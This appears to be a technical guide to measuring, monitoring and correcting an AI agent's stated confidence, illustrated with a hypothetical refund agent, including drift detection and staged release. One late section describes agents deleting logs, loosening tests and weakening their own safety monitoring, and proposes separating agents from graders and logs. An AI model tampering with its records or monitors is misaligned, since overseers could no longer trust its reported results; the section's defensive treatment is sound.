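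Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary post-run reviews to 0.01, far below the 0.30 for reviews that looked for bugs. A team should expect a higher ECE on new tasks, because on 100 tasks the observed success rate would usually differ from the model's true rate by about 4 points by chance alone. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would still do little to identify the failed fixes.

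When stated confidence contains little information, the best correction makes all the estimates nearly equal. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that Platt scaling often reduced calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03 but left the estimates in a narrow range near the average success rate. Platt scaling keeps the order of the estimates, so the narrow range may simply reflect how little information they contained originally, although the paper describes it as a loss of information.

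Correcting confidence separately for each type of work can improve ranking. Suppose the refund agent states 90% on every run but succeeds on 95% of domestic refunds and 70% of cross-border ones. A single formula would give both types the same estimate. If the team gives each type its own shift, the corrected estimates become 95% and 70%. With 10% of requests cross-border, the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.66, because the correction now uses the type of request as well as the agent's stated confidence.

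*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for questions from nine sources. The sources share one scale, but each has its own shift. A penalty keeps the shifts small unless the data strongly support larger ones, which helps avoid overcorrecting types with few past runs. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) similarly proposes local corrections for code repair, where a single formula has been unreliable.

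Telling the agent its past results is a less dependable remedy. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and told them the result of each contract they accepted. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. By the ninth contract, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, though Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 had learned to turn down more contracts and earned more as a result.

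### Using signals from the whole run

A correction can also improve ranking by using evidence that the agent's stated confidence leaves out. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) of Salesforce describe a calibrator that calculates 48 features of a run. Most are calculated from token probabilities and measure, for example, how certain the model was in its first and last steps, how much its certainty varied within a step, and how it changed between steps. Others describe the run's structure, such as its number of steps. A logistic regression combines the features into one probability of success.

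The table compares stated confidence with the version of the calibrator that keeps only the most useful features. SimpleQA tests factual questions, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge in many fields.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
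| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The gains in ranking on SimpleQA and GPQA are valuable, because a simple rescaling couldn't have produced them. On GPQA, rescaling the certainty of the last step reduced the ECE to 0.139 but left the AUROC at 0.610. On Humanity's Last Exam, most of the improvement probably comes from learning how rarely the agent succeeds.

A calibrator trained on one kind of task can fail on another. One trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, with an ECE of 0.070. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, about three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. It had a lower ECE than a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686).

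The method needs token probabilities, so the study used models that provide them, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A shop whose provider hides them could try basing a calibrator on its own logs, using features such as the number of failed tool calls or cards on file. The shop would need to test it separately, since the study's results don't cover those features.

### Training an agent on eventual outcomes

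A company that can train its model can reward it for accurate confidence. Hathidara did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in text-based simulations of household tasks. The agent attempted each task six times and stated its confidence at every step. When a run ended, each of its steps received a reward based on the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the whole run succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, the agent gets its best Brier score by stating the true probability of success, so exaggerating does not help. The training also rewarded success and included a term to keep the estimates from collapsing to 0% or 100%.

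Across four versions of this training, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from learning the average success rate. Failed runs lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Stating 5.7% at every step would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best of them did only slightly better than this constant estimate.

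Ranking improved in the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Training that rewarded only success and the correct format did not clearly improve ranking.

Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to see what the agents had learned. The agents had become better at recognising tasks they were likely to fail, but showed no clear improvement at telling a good attempt from a bad one. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did help them tell attempts apart, but only in the early steps.

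For a refund agent, the first ability would help the shop send difficult types of request to staff, but it wouldn't help the agent detect that it had just paid the wrong card on a type of request it usually handles well.

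## Tracking calibration over time

A correction fitted to an agent's behavior in May may no longer hold in August. To check whether the agent's stated confidence still matches its success rate, a team needs a log of past estimates and a way to tell a real change from chance.

### The calibration log

The log has one row for each checked run. For the refund agent, a row might look like this:

| Field | Example |
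|---|---|
| Run | 48211, on 3 June |
| Agent version | 4.2 |
| Task type | Damaged goods, domestic |
| Stated confidence | 0.90, saved when the run ended |
| Corrected confidence | 0.86, using the correction fitted in May |
| Outcome | Correct refund on the paying card |
| Date of outcome | 10 June |
| Why staff checked it | Weekly random sample, 1 run in 50 |

The program must save each confidence estimate before anyone knows the outcome, because the outcome could influence a later estimate. It should keep both the original and corrected estimates, since every new correction starts from the original.

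The log should record the outcome of the agent's own decision. If the agent directs a refund to the wrong card and staff fix it before payment, the log should record a failure, even though the customer is satisfied. Otherwise corrected errors will count as successes, and the agent will look underconfident on the runs that people watch most closely. Medicine has a similar problem. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that using a prediction model can change the outcomes it predicts and so make it less accurate.

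### Why monthly figures mislead

Monthly values of the expected calibration error (ECE) are hard to compare when the number of checked runs changes, because chance raises the ECE, and raises it more in smaller samples. With the coding agent's confidence levels, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated agent an average ECE of about 0.04 over 200 runs and about 0.085 over 40. An agent can therefore seem to get worse in a month when fewer reviewers are available, even if its calibration hasn't changed. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, shows that with ten outcomes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can look badly overconfident. Small samples are common because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, every labelled agent run requires model calls, tool use and human checking.

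Testing each period for significance brings back the problem of repeated checks. With a 5% test on each of 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05/30 keeps that chance below 5% for one month, but the team has to fix the number of tests in advance, which is a problem because a deployed agent has no planned end date.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because a test will reject an agent for a harmless error. With 100,000 outcomes, an agent that states 90% confidence and succeeds 89.5% of the time clearly fails the test. Valentin recommends allowing a tolerance, typically 1 to 5 percentage points, and testing only for overconfidence where underconfidence does no harm.

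### The calibration CUSUM chart

Factories have used cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts since the 1950s to catch small, lasting changes in a process. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt the chart to stated probabilities. The team first corrects the agent's confidence, then specifies a miscalibration that it wants to detect. Each outcome gets a score:

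score = ln(probability of the outcome under the specified miscalibration / probability of the outcome if the confidence is right)

The chart adds up the scores but never falls below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

The miscalibration has the same form as the log-odds correction, a shift and a scale. Suppose the shop wants to detect when stated odds are twice the true odds. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the true odds would be 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.818. A success then scores ln(0.818/0.9), or −0.095, and a failure scores ln(0.182/0.1), or +0.598. At a confidence of 0.5, a failure scores only +0.288, because a failure there is less surprising.

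When the total is at zero, a success on a run where the agent stated 90% confidence leaves it there. A failure at the same confidence raises it to 0.598, four successes then lower it to 0.217, and another failure raises it to 0.815. If the 90% is accurate, the scores average −0.026 per run and the total keeps returning to zero. If the stated odds are double the true odds, the scores average +0.031 and the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, a year of good results would build up a large negative total, and the chart would take months to show a decline.

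To set the alarm limit, a program simulates thousands of outcomes at each step, assuming that the agent's stated confidence is right, and scores them in the same way as the real outcomes. It sets the limit so that only a small share of the simulated totals exceed it, then discards those totals and continues from the rest. This keeps the chance of a false alarm the same at every step, even when the agent's confidence varies.

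Franck and colleagues tested the chart with the chance of a false alarm at each step set to 0.5%, which should give one about every 200 steps. The table shows the average number of steps before an alarm.

| Stated confidence | One outcome per step | Three outcomes per step |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 225–234 | 207–212 |
| Odds twice the true odds | 38 | 19 |
| Odds half the true odds | 37 | 20 |
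| Too extreme (log-odds doubled) | 28 | 16 |
| Too cautious (log-odds halved) | 43 | 18 |

The waits would probably be longer for a refund agent. The simulated forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, while each run of an agent that always states 96% provides only about a third as much evidence of doubled odds. The chart was also set to detect exactly the miscalibration that was present.

With the false-alarm chance set at 0.5% per run, a company that checks 200 runs a week would get about one false alarm a week. If it instead treated each week as one step and set the chance at 1%, it would get one about every two years. If the agent states 90% confidence on all 200 runs and its success rate falls to 82%, the weekly chart has a better than 80% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. That calculation assumes independent runs, so it would be less reliable if a few customers accounted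 for many of the runs.

The paper also includes an image test, in which a neural network estimated the probability that a picture showed a vehicle rather than an animal. Its training and correction had left out birds and planes. The chart raised no alarm for 3,500 pictures. Then birds and planes began to make up half the stream, and the chart raised an alarm 33 pictures later. Only two of four charts, each designed for a different kind of miscalibration, detected the change, so a team that doesn't know which kind to expect should run several. A new kind of request that arrives only occasionally would take longer to detect.

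Franck and colleagues advise against simply fitting a new correction after an alarm and carrying on, because the cause may be a new model version or a kind of input that the old correction never covered.

### Betting that nothing has changed

An e-process limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM chart eventually gives one, and its settings determine only how often. The e-process uses the same kind of bets as Li's test for a change in an AI judge, but here the program bets against the claim that the agent's confidence is calibrated. It starts with a stake of 1 and raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

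The CUSUM scores can serve as bets. At a confidence of 0.9, a success multiplies the stake by 0.818/0.9, or 0.909, and a failure multiplies it by 0.182/0.1, or 1.818. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.909 + 0.1 × 1.818 = 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that a stake starting at 1 ever reaches 20 to 5%. If the stated odds are twice the true odds from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 100 runs.

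Calibration usually fails later, however. During 5,000 calibrated runs the stake shrinks almost to nothing, and it would then take more than 4,000 overconfident runs to recover and reach 20. In March, *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduced PITMonitor, which divides the stake among bets that start at every possible moment. It puts half on a change at the first outcome, a sixth on the second, a twelfth on the third, and so on. In the refund example, this would cut the wait to about 650 runs, which is still long because the bet that starts at run 5,000 gets a tiny share of the stake.

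PITMonitor itself uses a different bet. It is designed for models that predict a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, with a range of uncertainty. For each outcome, it calculates the probability integral transform (PIT), the outcome's position within the predicted range on a scale from 0 to 1. It then ranks that position among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. If some ranks start to appear more often, PITMonitor bets on them and the stake grows.

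Farran tested this on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 outcomes for an abrupt change and 189 for a gradual one. When the change affected only part of the inputs and spread in stages, the delay was 1,919 outcomes, more than three-quarters of the 2,500 after the change began. A refund agent that became overconfident only about gift cards would present a similar problem.

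An older detector called ADWIN did better on this benchmark. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams and detected the change in the rest, taking 27, 27 and 115 outcomes to do so. PITMonitor's advantage is its lifetime limit on false alarms, which ADWIN lacks. That limit assumes outcomes are independent and come from a stable process until the change. The evidence of a change also fades as new outcomes fill the history, so PITMonitor can miss a weak change that comes after a long stable period.

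PITMonitor detects change, not miscalibration. It won't flag an agent that has always been overconfident by 20 points, but it might flag one that becomes better calibrated. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) began a line of work on methods that teams can use to test calibration itself.

The artificial streams also involved predicting numbers, whereas a refund is either right or wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a failure corresponds to the bottom tenth of the 0-to-1 scale and a success to the rest. The program would have to pick a random point within the part that matches the outcome, using a formula from Grob, Daniele and Ziegel's *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), and this randomness adds noise.

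It is simpler to bet on success and failure directly. Valentin gives a formula for doing so with a specified success rate, and *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) presents a test that can detect almost any form of miscalibration in yes-or-no forecasts. If the shop corrects the agent's confidence and then tests the corrected values, an alarm means something has changed since the correction. Neither Farran nor Franck and colleagues tested their methods on AI agents, so a shop should try any monitor on its old logs, with planted errors, before relying on it.

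### Late outcomes

A shop may need a week to confirm a refund. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives confirmation delays of several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions.

Failures are often known before successes. Suppose a run counts as a failure as soon as someone complains, but as a success only after seven days without a complaint. Three days after a set of runs, the only known outcomes will be failures. A chart that adds outcomes as they arrive will give a false alarm, so operators should add every run exactly seven days after it finishes, whatever its result.

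Delay can also invalidate an e-process. Before Monday's outcomes arrive, the agent has already stated its confidence on six more days of runs, and a single payment outage could affect them all. Grob and colleagues face this problem with inflation forecasts that look several months ahead. One remedy is to keep a separate stake for each day of the week, so that each outcome is known before the next bet on that stake. The program averages the highest values the stakes have reached, and with a seven-day delay that average must reach 20 × e × ln 7, or about 106, instead of 20.

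Filling in pending outcomes with the agent's own estimates is circular when the goal is to track calibration. If the shop counts each pending run stated at 90% as nine-tenths of a success, the agent will look calibrated however those runs turn out. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses this method for a different purpose, to estimate a classifier's current performance. It helped with some measures on some real datasets, but the error in the estimates depends on how well calibrated the classifier is.

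### Outcomes known only for doubtful runs

Suppose the agent states 95% confidence that it will succeed on each of 1,000 runs, and 950 of them succeed. Staff review only the 100 runs that led to a complaint or an automatic flag, and find 40 failures. The recorded success rate is therefore 60%, although the agent is perfectly calibrated.

Choosing which runs to check by stated confidence alone does much less harm. If the shop checks every run below 70% and a random 1 in 50 of the others, it gets an unbiased estimate of the success rate at each confidence level. Only figures that combine levels, such as the ECE, need weighting. If the choice also depends on something else related to success, such as the refund amount, the team must also weight the runs within each level. Runs that staff checked because of a complaint can stay in the log, but the team should leave them out of the chart.

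Some outcomes can never be observed. In Prati and de Faria's example, a lender learns whether accepted applicants repay but never learns whether rejected ones would have. An agent that hands its least confident cases to staff creates the same gap, and after a few months nobody knows whether it would still be right half the time when it reports 50% confidence. The shop can fill the gap by having the agent propose decisions for a random share of those cases, without paying anything, and comparing the proposals with what staff decided.

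### A change in the work

A shift in the mix of requests can look like lost calibration. An agent that states 90% confidence on every run, but succeeds on 95% of domestic refunds and 70% of cross-border ones, looks calibrated while cross-border requests make up 20% of the total. If that share rises to 40%, the agent's overall success rate falls to 85% and the chart will eventually give an alarm.

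The alarm is still useful, because anyone who relies on the 90% is now wrong by five points. But the remedy is to give each type of request its own correction, not to look for a fault in the agent. If the log shows steady success rates within each task type, the team can tell that the mix has changed.

Some changes in difficulty don't follow any recorded type. Prati and de Faria suggest monitoring rates that don't depend on how common each outcome is. For an agent, these could be the share of successful runs that received high confidence and the share of failed runs that received low confidence. Suppose 90% of successes get high confidence and 60% of failures get low confidence. When 90% of all runs succeed, 95% of high-confidence runs succeed. When only 80% of all runs succeed, that figure drops to 90%, even though the agent separates successes from failures as well as before. In tests on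 artificial and real data, a detector based on such rates gave no extra false alarms when only the proportions of outcomes changed, while detectors based on the error rate did.

### A change of version

No published study appears to follow one deployed agent's calibration through successive releases. The Princeton comparison of 15 models comes closest for agents, but it used fixed benchmarks and did not follow a deployed agent.

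Developers' own reports are of little help in tracking calibration over time. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed reports on major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics in any of the reports it lists. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed recent reports from nine model families and also found that later releases had not continued GPT-4's practice of reporting calibration.

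Research on models without tools suggests that a method for estimating confidence can look sound after an update and still miss what has changed. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) used saved copies of three open models from different stages of training to compare methods that had no access to the later copies with methods trained on them. It then examined trivia questions that one copy answered correctly and another got wrong, where a good estimate should change along with the answer.

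For the Marin 8B model, confidence based on the model's probability of repeating its answer had an AUROC of 0.886 on all the quiz questions, nearly equal to the 0.890 of a method trained on the later copies. On the questions where the copies differed, its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.825 for the trained method. An overall figure can hide this weakness because the difficulty of most questions doesn't change between copies. Training one estimator on several copies at once improved the results.

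A new version of a refund agent may handle more requests correctly overall but fail on some that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined such failures in six model updates. The new model's confidence predicted these failures best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on code and harder mathematics.

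Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested whether a separate program that predicts success from a partly finished run still works on a new agent. The data covered ten models on 500 programming tasks, with each model treated in turn as the new agent. Cao found no broad pattern of agent-specific errors, but the program was overconfident by about 14 points when predicting success for GPT-5 mini and by about 11 points when predicting failure for Claude Opus 4.6. A second benchmark did not confirm either error. The results favour checking each new version over assuming that the old correction will always hold or always fail.

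An old correction may also work only partly. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* applied a correction fitted on ordinary text to the same text in capital letters. This reduced the calibration error from 0.260 to 0.169, while a correction fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. For a fine-tuned version of the model, the old correction achieved less than 40% of the possible improvement.

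Before releasing a new version, the team can run it and the old one on the same stored tasks and record the confidence of both. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends such a comparison on a fixed set whenever the model or its settings change. If both versions pass 90% of the tasks but average confidence rises from 92% to 97%, the new version is five points more overconfident on those tasks. The team can use this difference as an initial correction, but should later replace it with one based on live outcomes, because live requests may be easier or harder than the stored tasks.

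### What clinical models show about refitting

Medicine has the longest record of calibration drift. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted 5.6% mortality, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The predicted odds of death rose from 1.4 to 2.9 times the observed odds.

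A model can lose calibration while still ranking patients well. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built models from 2003 hospital data and followed their performance until 2012. The models' AUROC, which measures how well they rank patients by risk, stayed at about 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* reports that random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models, though calibration worsened for every type. A team that tracks only an agent's AUROC could miss a similar decline in calibration.

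Some medical models are refitted on a regular schedule. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* notes that QRISK, which predicts heart disease and stroke, is updated every year. Davis and colleagues conclude that models should be updated in response to periods of rapid drift, not only on a schedule. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), whose researchers built a system that monitors for drift as outcomes arrive, describes fixed schedules as inefficient and sometimes harmful.

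In simulations from *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, when the rate of events stayed constant, updated models were further from perfect calibration than a model that was never updated. When the rate changed, the model that was never updated got steadily worse, and updating helped. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked best, but advises teams to consider how much data they have.

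These findings are consistent if refitting helps only when the change in calibration is larger than the noise in the new data. Suppose the refund agent reports 90% confidence and is overconfident by 2 points. With 50 new outcomes, the standard error of its success rate is more than 4 points, so replacing the old estimate with the new rate would increase the error about two times in three. With 200 outcomes, the replacement would increase the error about one time in three. Adjusting only the shift needs less data than adjusting both the shift and the scale.

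Measuring calibration over a longer history reduces noise, but the older outcomes may come from a version of the agent that is no longer in use. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, used the latest 2,000 patients as a compromise. A team that checks 200 agent runs a week would need ten weeks to collect 2,000 outcomes, and it may release several versions in that time.

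Pooling can also hide opposite errors, such as overconfidence in spring and underconfidence in autumn. The test in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) stores only a few totals for each risk group, so a program can update it with every new patient. Totals kept since deployment show whether the model has been calibrated over the whole period. The paper recommends restarting the totals every month or quarter to follow drift.

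For the refund agent, reasonable rules might be:

| Event | Chart | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a prompt or tool change that alters decisions | Restart | Start from the stored-task comparison; refit after about 200 live outcomes |
| Small change with the same offline results and confidence | Continue and mark the date | Keep, and pool the outcomes |
| More requests of a harder type | Keep a separate chart for each type | Give each type its own shift |
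| Tool fault, now repaired | Restart after the repair | Keep, and leave the affected runs out of the next fit |
| Alarm with no known cause | Read the failed runs behind it | Add a temporary shift while the search continues |

Every restart of an e-process brings a new chance of a false alarm. If the process restarts at each of 12 releases a year and the alarm threshold is 20, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year could be as high as 46%. Raising the threshold to 240 keeps that chance at or below 5%, but overconfidence then takes longer to detect.

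## Using the measurements to release, restrict or roll back an agent

A team can respond to a measurement by releasing a new version, restricting what the agent may do, rolling back to an earlier version or changing nothing. It should write down in advance which result leads to which response, because people who have spent weeks on a change can easily find reasons to release it.

### One change from first test to full release

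Suppose the shop wants to replace version 4.2 of the refund agent with version 4.3. The only change is a new prompt that explains how to split a refund between a gift card and a credit card. Pan and colleagues, in their work on reliability engineering, recommend documenting every such change and retesting whatever it affects. Before the first test, the team agrees on this plan:

| Stage | Number that decides | Who decides | Stop or roll back if |
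|---|---|---|---|
| Offline comparison on 300 tasks | Lower end of the 95% range for the change in pass rate | Engineering lead | It is below −2 points |
| Forbidden actions in 1,500 offline trials | Number of violations | Head of payments | There is even one |
| 5% of customers for one week | Violations and tool errors in all runs | Engineer on duty | There is one violation, or errors double |
| 25% of customers for two weeks | Share of customers who ask about the same refund again within seven days | Customer service manager | The share is clearly higher than for version 4.2 |
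| All customers | Failure rate in the weekly random sample | Customer service manager | There is one violation, or a confirmed rise in failures |

In the paired comparison, version 4.3 scores 2.7 points higher than the old version, with a range from −0.2 to +5.6. The whole range is above the limit of −2, so version 4.3 can go on to the next stage. An engineer still reads the six tasks that only the old version passed.

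The forbidden actions are refunding more than the customer paid, refunding to a card that didn't pay for the order, and paying before the identity check. Anthropic describes two basic ways to combine graders: require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or require every grader to pass. Forbidden actions need the second, because an agent can take one and still reach the threshold on a weighted total.

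If 1,500 trials contain no violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.2% on the true rate. The real bound is looser because five trials of the same task aren't independent. Even a rate of 0.2% could mean 20 violations a week in live use, so the shop also needs a program between the agent and the payment system that rejects any forbidden refund the agent requests. Pan and colleagues recommend independent checks of this kind, which the agent can't waive. A rejected request still counts as a violation in the table, even though no money moved.

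Next, the shop assigns 5% of customers at random to version 4.3, and customers who write again get the same version. Everyone else gets version 4.2 during the same week. If the team compared version 4.3 with last month's results instead, it might blame the prompt for failures caused by a bank outage.

This stage limits the damage from a bad release. A fault in 2% of runs would affect about 10 of the 500 runs on the new version, compared with 200 runs a week after a full release. But a week without faults is weak evidence that the new version has no rare ones. A fault that affects one run in a hundred has a 99% chance of appearing in the 500 runs, while one that affects one in a thousand has only a 39% chance.

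An unnecessary rollback at 5% of traffic delays the team, while a missed fault could soon reach every customer. The engineer on duty should therefore be able to roll back alone, without waiting for a statistically significant result. Moving to the next stage should require a second person's agreement.

The team can detect smaller losses once the new version handles 25% of runs. Suppose 6% of customers normally ask about the same refund again within seven days. Two weeks at this stage give about 5,000 runs on the new version and 15,000 on the old, enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7.1%. In the first live week, the share would have needed to reach about 9.5% for the same chance of detection. The team has to wait seven days after the last run before comparing the two versions.

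Human review is much less sensitive. If the shop splits its 200 weekly reviews evenly, it has 200 for each version after two weeks, and the difference in failure rates has a margin of ±3.8 points. Ruling out a 2-point increase would take about 1,500 reviews per version, even if the versions were equally good. That would take 15 weeks, longer than most shops would wait. At this stage reviewers are most useful for finding kinds of failure that the automatic measures miss.

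After the full release, spot review continues as before. The shop can also leave 5% of customers on version 4.2 for another month. If results then fall for both versions, the prompt is probably not the cause, and rolling it back won't help.

Rolling back an agent does not undo the refund errors that the faulty version made. The team needs a list of the customers that version served so that staff can correct their refunds. Restoring the old prompt can also bring back an outdated return policy, and notes saved by the new version may still affect the old one. Rehearsing a rollback before the release is worthwhile.

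### Restricting an agent without replacing it

Bilal and colleagues propose levels of authority for agents that run computer networks. Each level specifies which tools the agent may use to read information, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it can't bypass. It also sets spending or time limits, rollback duties and the records needed for an audit. They separate the power to draft a change from the power to apply it.

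A refund agent could have four levels of permission. At the first, it answers questions using the order records. At the second, it drafts refunds for staff to approve. At the third, it pays refunds of up to $100 itself, and at the fourth, it pays any refund the policy allows. If the agent starts making errors on gift-card refunds, the shop can require staff approval for those again and keep the agent's permissions for other refunds unchanged.

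Drafts also provide evidence for giving the agent more authority. If staff check 300 drafts of one type and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. This estimate holds only if staff don't accept drafts just because they look plausible.

Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change live systems. Much of the support for staged release comes from ordinary software and network operations, so a shop should be more cautious about letting an agent make payments than about letting it answer questions.

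### Using confidence to decide which runs a person checks

The coding agent stated 0.9 confidence on 100 of its 200 runs, and 80 of those succeeded. If the company accepts all 100 without review, it accepts 20 failures. Reviewers read the other 100 runs, where they can catch the remaining 44 of the agent's 64 failures.

Whether that is acceptable depends on costs. Checking a run is worthwhile when the expected loss from leaving it alone exceeds the cost of the check. This gives a threshold:

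threshold = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a missed failure)

A person checks runs whose confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a check costs $5, always finds the fault, and prevents a loss of $40. The threshold is then 1 − 5/40, or 0.875, so the company would skip the check for runs with a stated confidence of 0.9. But the correction fitted to this agent's past runs lowers 0.9 to 0.82, below the threshold, so a person should check these runs. Checking all 100 runs costs $500, while their 20 failures would cost $800 if left unchecked.

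Instead of correcting each estimate, the company could raise the threshold for stated confidence from 0.875 to about 0.94, which has the same effect. The 0.94 is an extrapolation, because the agent never stated a confidence above 0.9 in these 200 runs. Neither method shows which 20 of the 100 runs failed.

The threshold should also rise with the amount at stake. If a missed failure costs the shop the whole refund, the threshold is 0.75 for a $20 refund and 0.99 for a $500 refund. Confirming that an agent succeeds 99% of the time takes hundreds of checked outcomes, so it is simpler to send all large refunds to a person.

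Some accepted runs still need random checks. Without them, the company could neither update the correction nor notice a new fault among the most confident runs. Suppose the shop accepts 1,000 runs a week with a corrected confidence of 95% and checks 50 of them at random. It could investigate whenever it finds six or more failures. If the true success rate were 95%, it would find that many by chance in about 4% of weeks. If the rate fell to 85%, it would have a 78% chance of catching the drop in the first week. After any calibration alarm, people should check more runs until the team has fitted a new correction.

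Pan and colleagues consider a system reliable when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. A shop that records every handover as a failure would encourage its engineers to build an agent that guesses, so it should count handovers separately, as the scorecard does.

### When the measurements disagree

| Signals | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Offline steady, live falling | New kinds of request; a changed tool; outdated tasks | Compare live failures by request type, then replay some offline |
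| Offline falling, live steady | Broken tasks or graders; a fault too rare for the live sample | Rerun the reference solutions and read the newly failed tasks |
| Success steady, calibration falling | A new version that states different confidence; gains on some requests that hide losses on others | Compare confidence and success by version and request type |
| Success falling, calibration steady | Harder requests that the agent recognises as hard | Compare success by request type and send the hardest to staff |
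| Judge and human reviewers diverging | An updated judge; a new style of reply; reviewers using a new policy | Rescore the labelled anchor runs, and have a second person review disputed runs blind |
| Reviewed success steady, repeat requests rising | False confirmations; failures that appear late | Compare closing messages with payments, and review older runs again |
| Success rising, violations rising | A shortcut that skips a required step | Hold the release and read every violation |
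| Every score suddenly better | Leaked answers; cheating; missing records of failures | Read successful runs and count the logged runs |

Suppose the offline score stays at 90% while the failures found in a weekly review of 200 cases rise from 8 to 16. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time, but the first checks take little effort, so the team shouldn't wait for more data. The team finds that 11 of the 16 failures involve gift cards, compared with 1 of the 8 before. That afternoon it starts requiring staff approval for gift-card refunds. It then replays the failed requests in the test environment, and the agent passes them all. The test copy of the gift-card service probably differs from the live one, so an engineer compares the two.

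If the judge and the reviewers disagree, the team shouldn't release anything based on the judge's verdicts until it knows which of them has changed.

### Keeping the agent away from its own measurements

If an agent can edit its logs, graders or monitors, the team can't tell whether a good score came from good work or from an altered record. An agent might alter them without intending to deceive anyone. An agent told to free disk space might delete old logs, and one told to make the tests pass might loosen a test. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

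Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted software account. For the refund agent, this means a separate system writes the log, and the agent's account can't change or delete entries. The agent also can't edit the graders or alarm settings. Someone outside the release team must approve any change to either, because an engineer under pressure to ship could loosen a grader too. Bilal and colleagues add that a document listing an agent's duties doesn't enforce them.

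The shop also needs a record from outside its own systems. If the bank's file shows 6,000 refunds in a week and the log shows 5,988, someone has to trace the missing 12. The team should treat an unexplained gap as a monitoring fault and keep those runs in the failure rate.

### What law and official guidance require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act is the main European rule on monitoring after release, and it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider (broadly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

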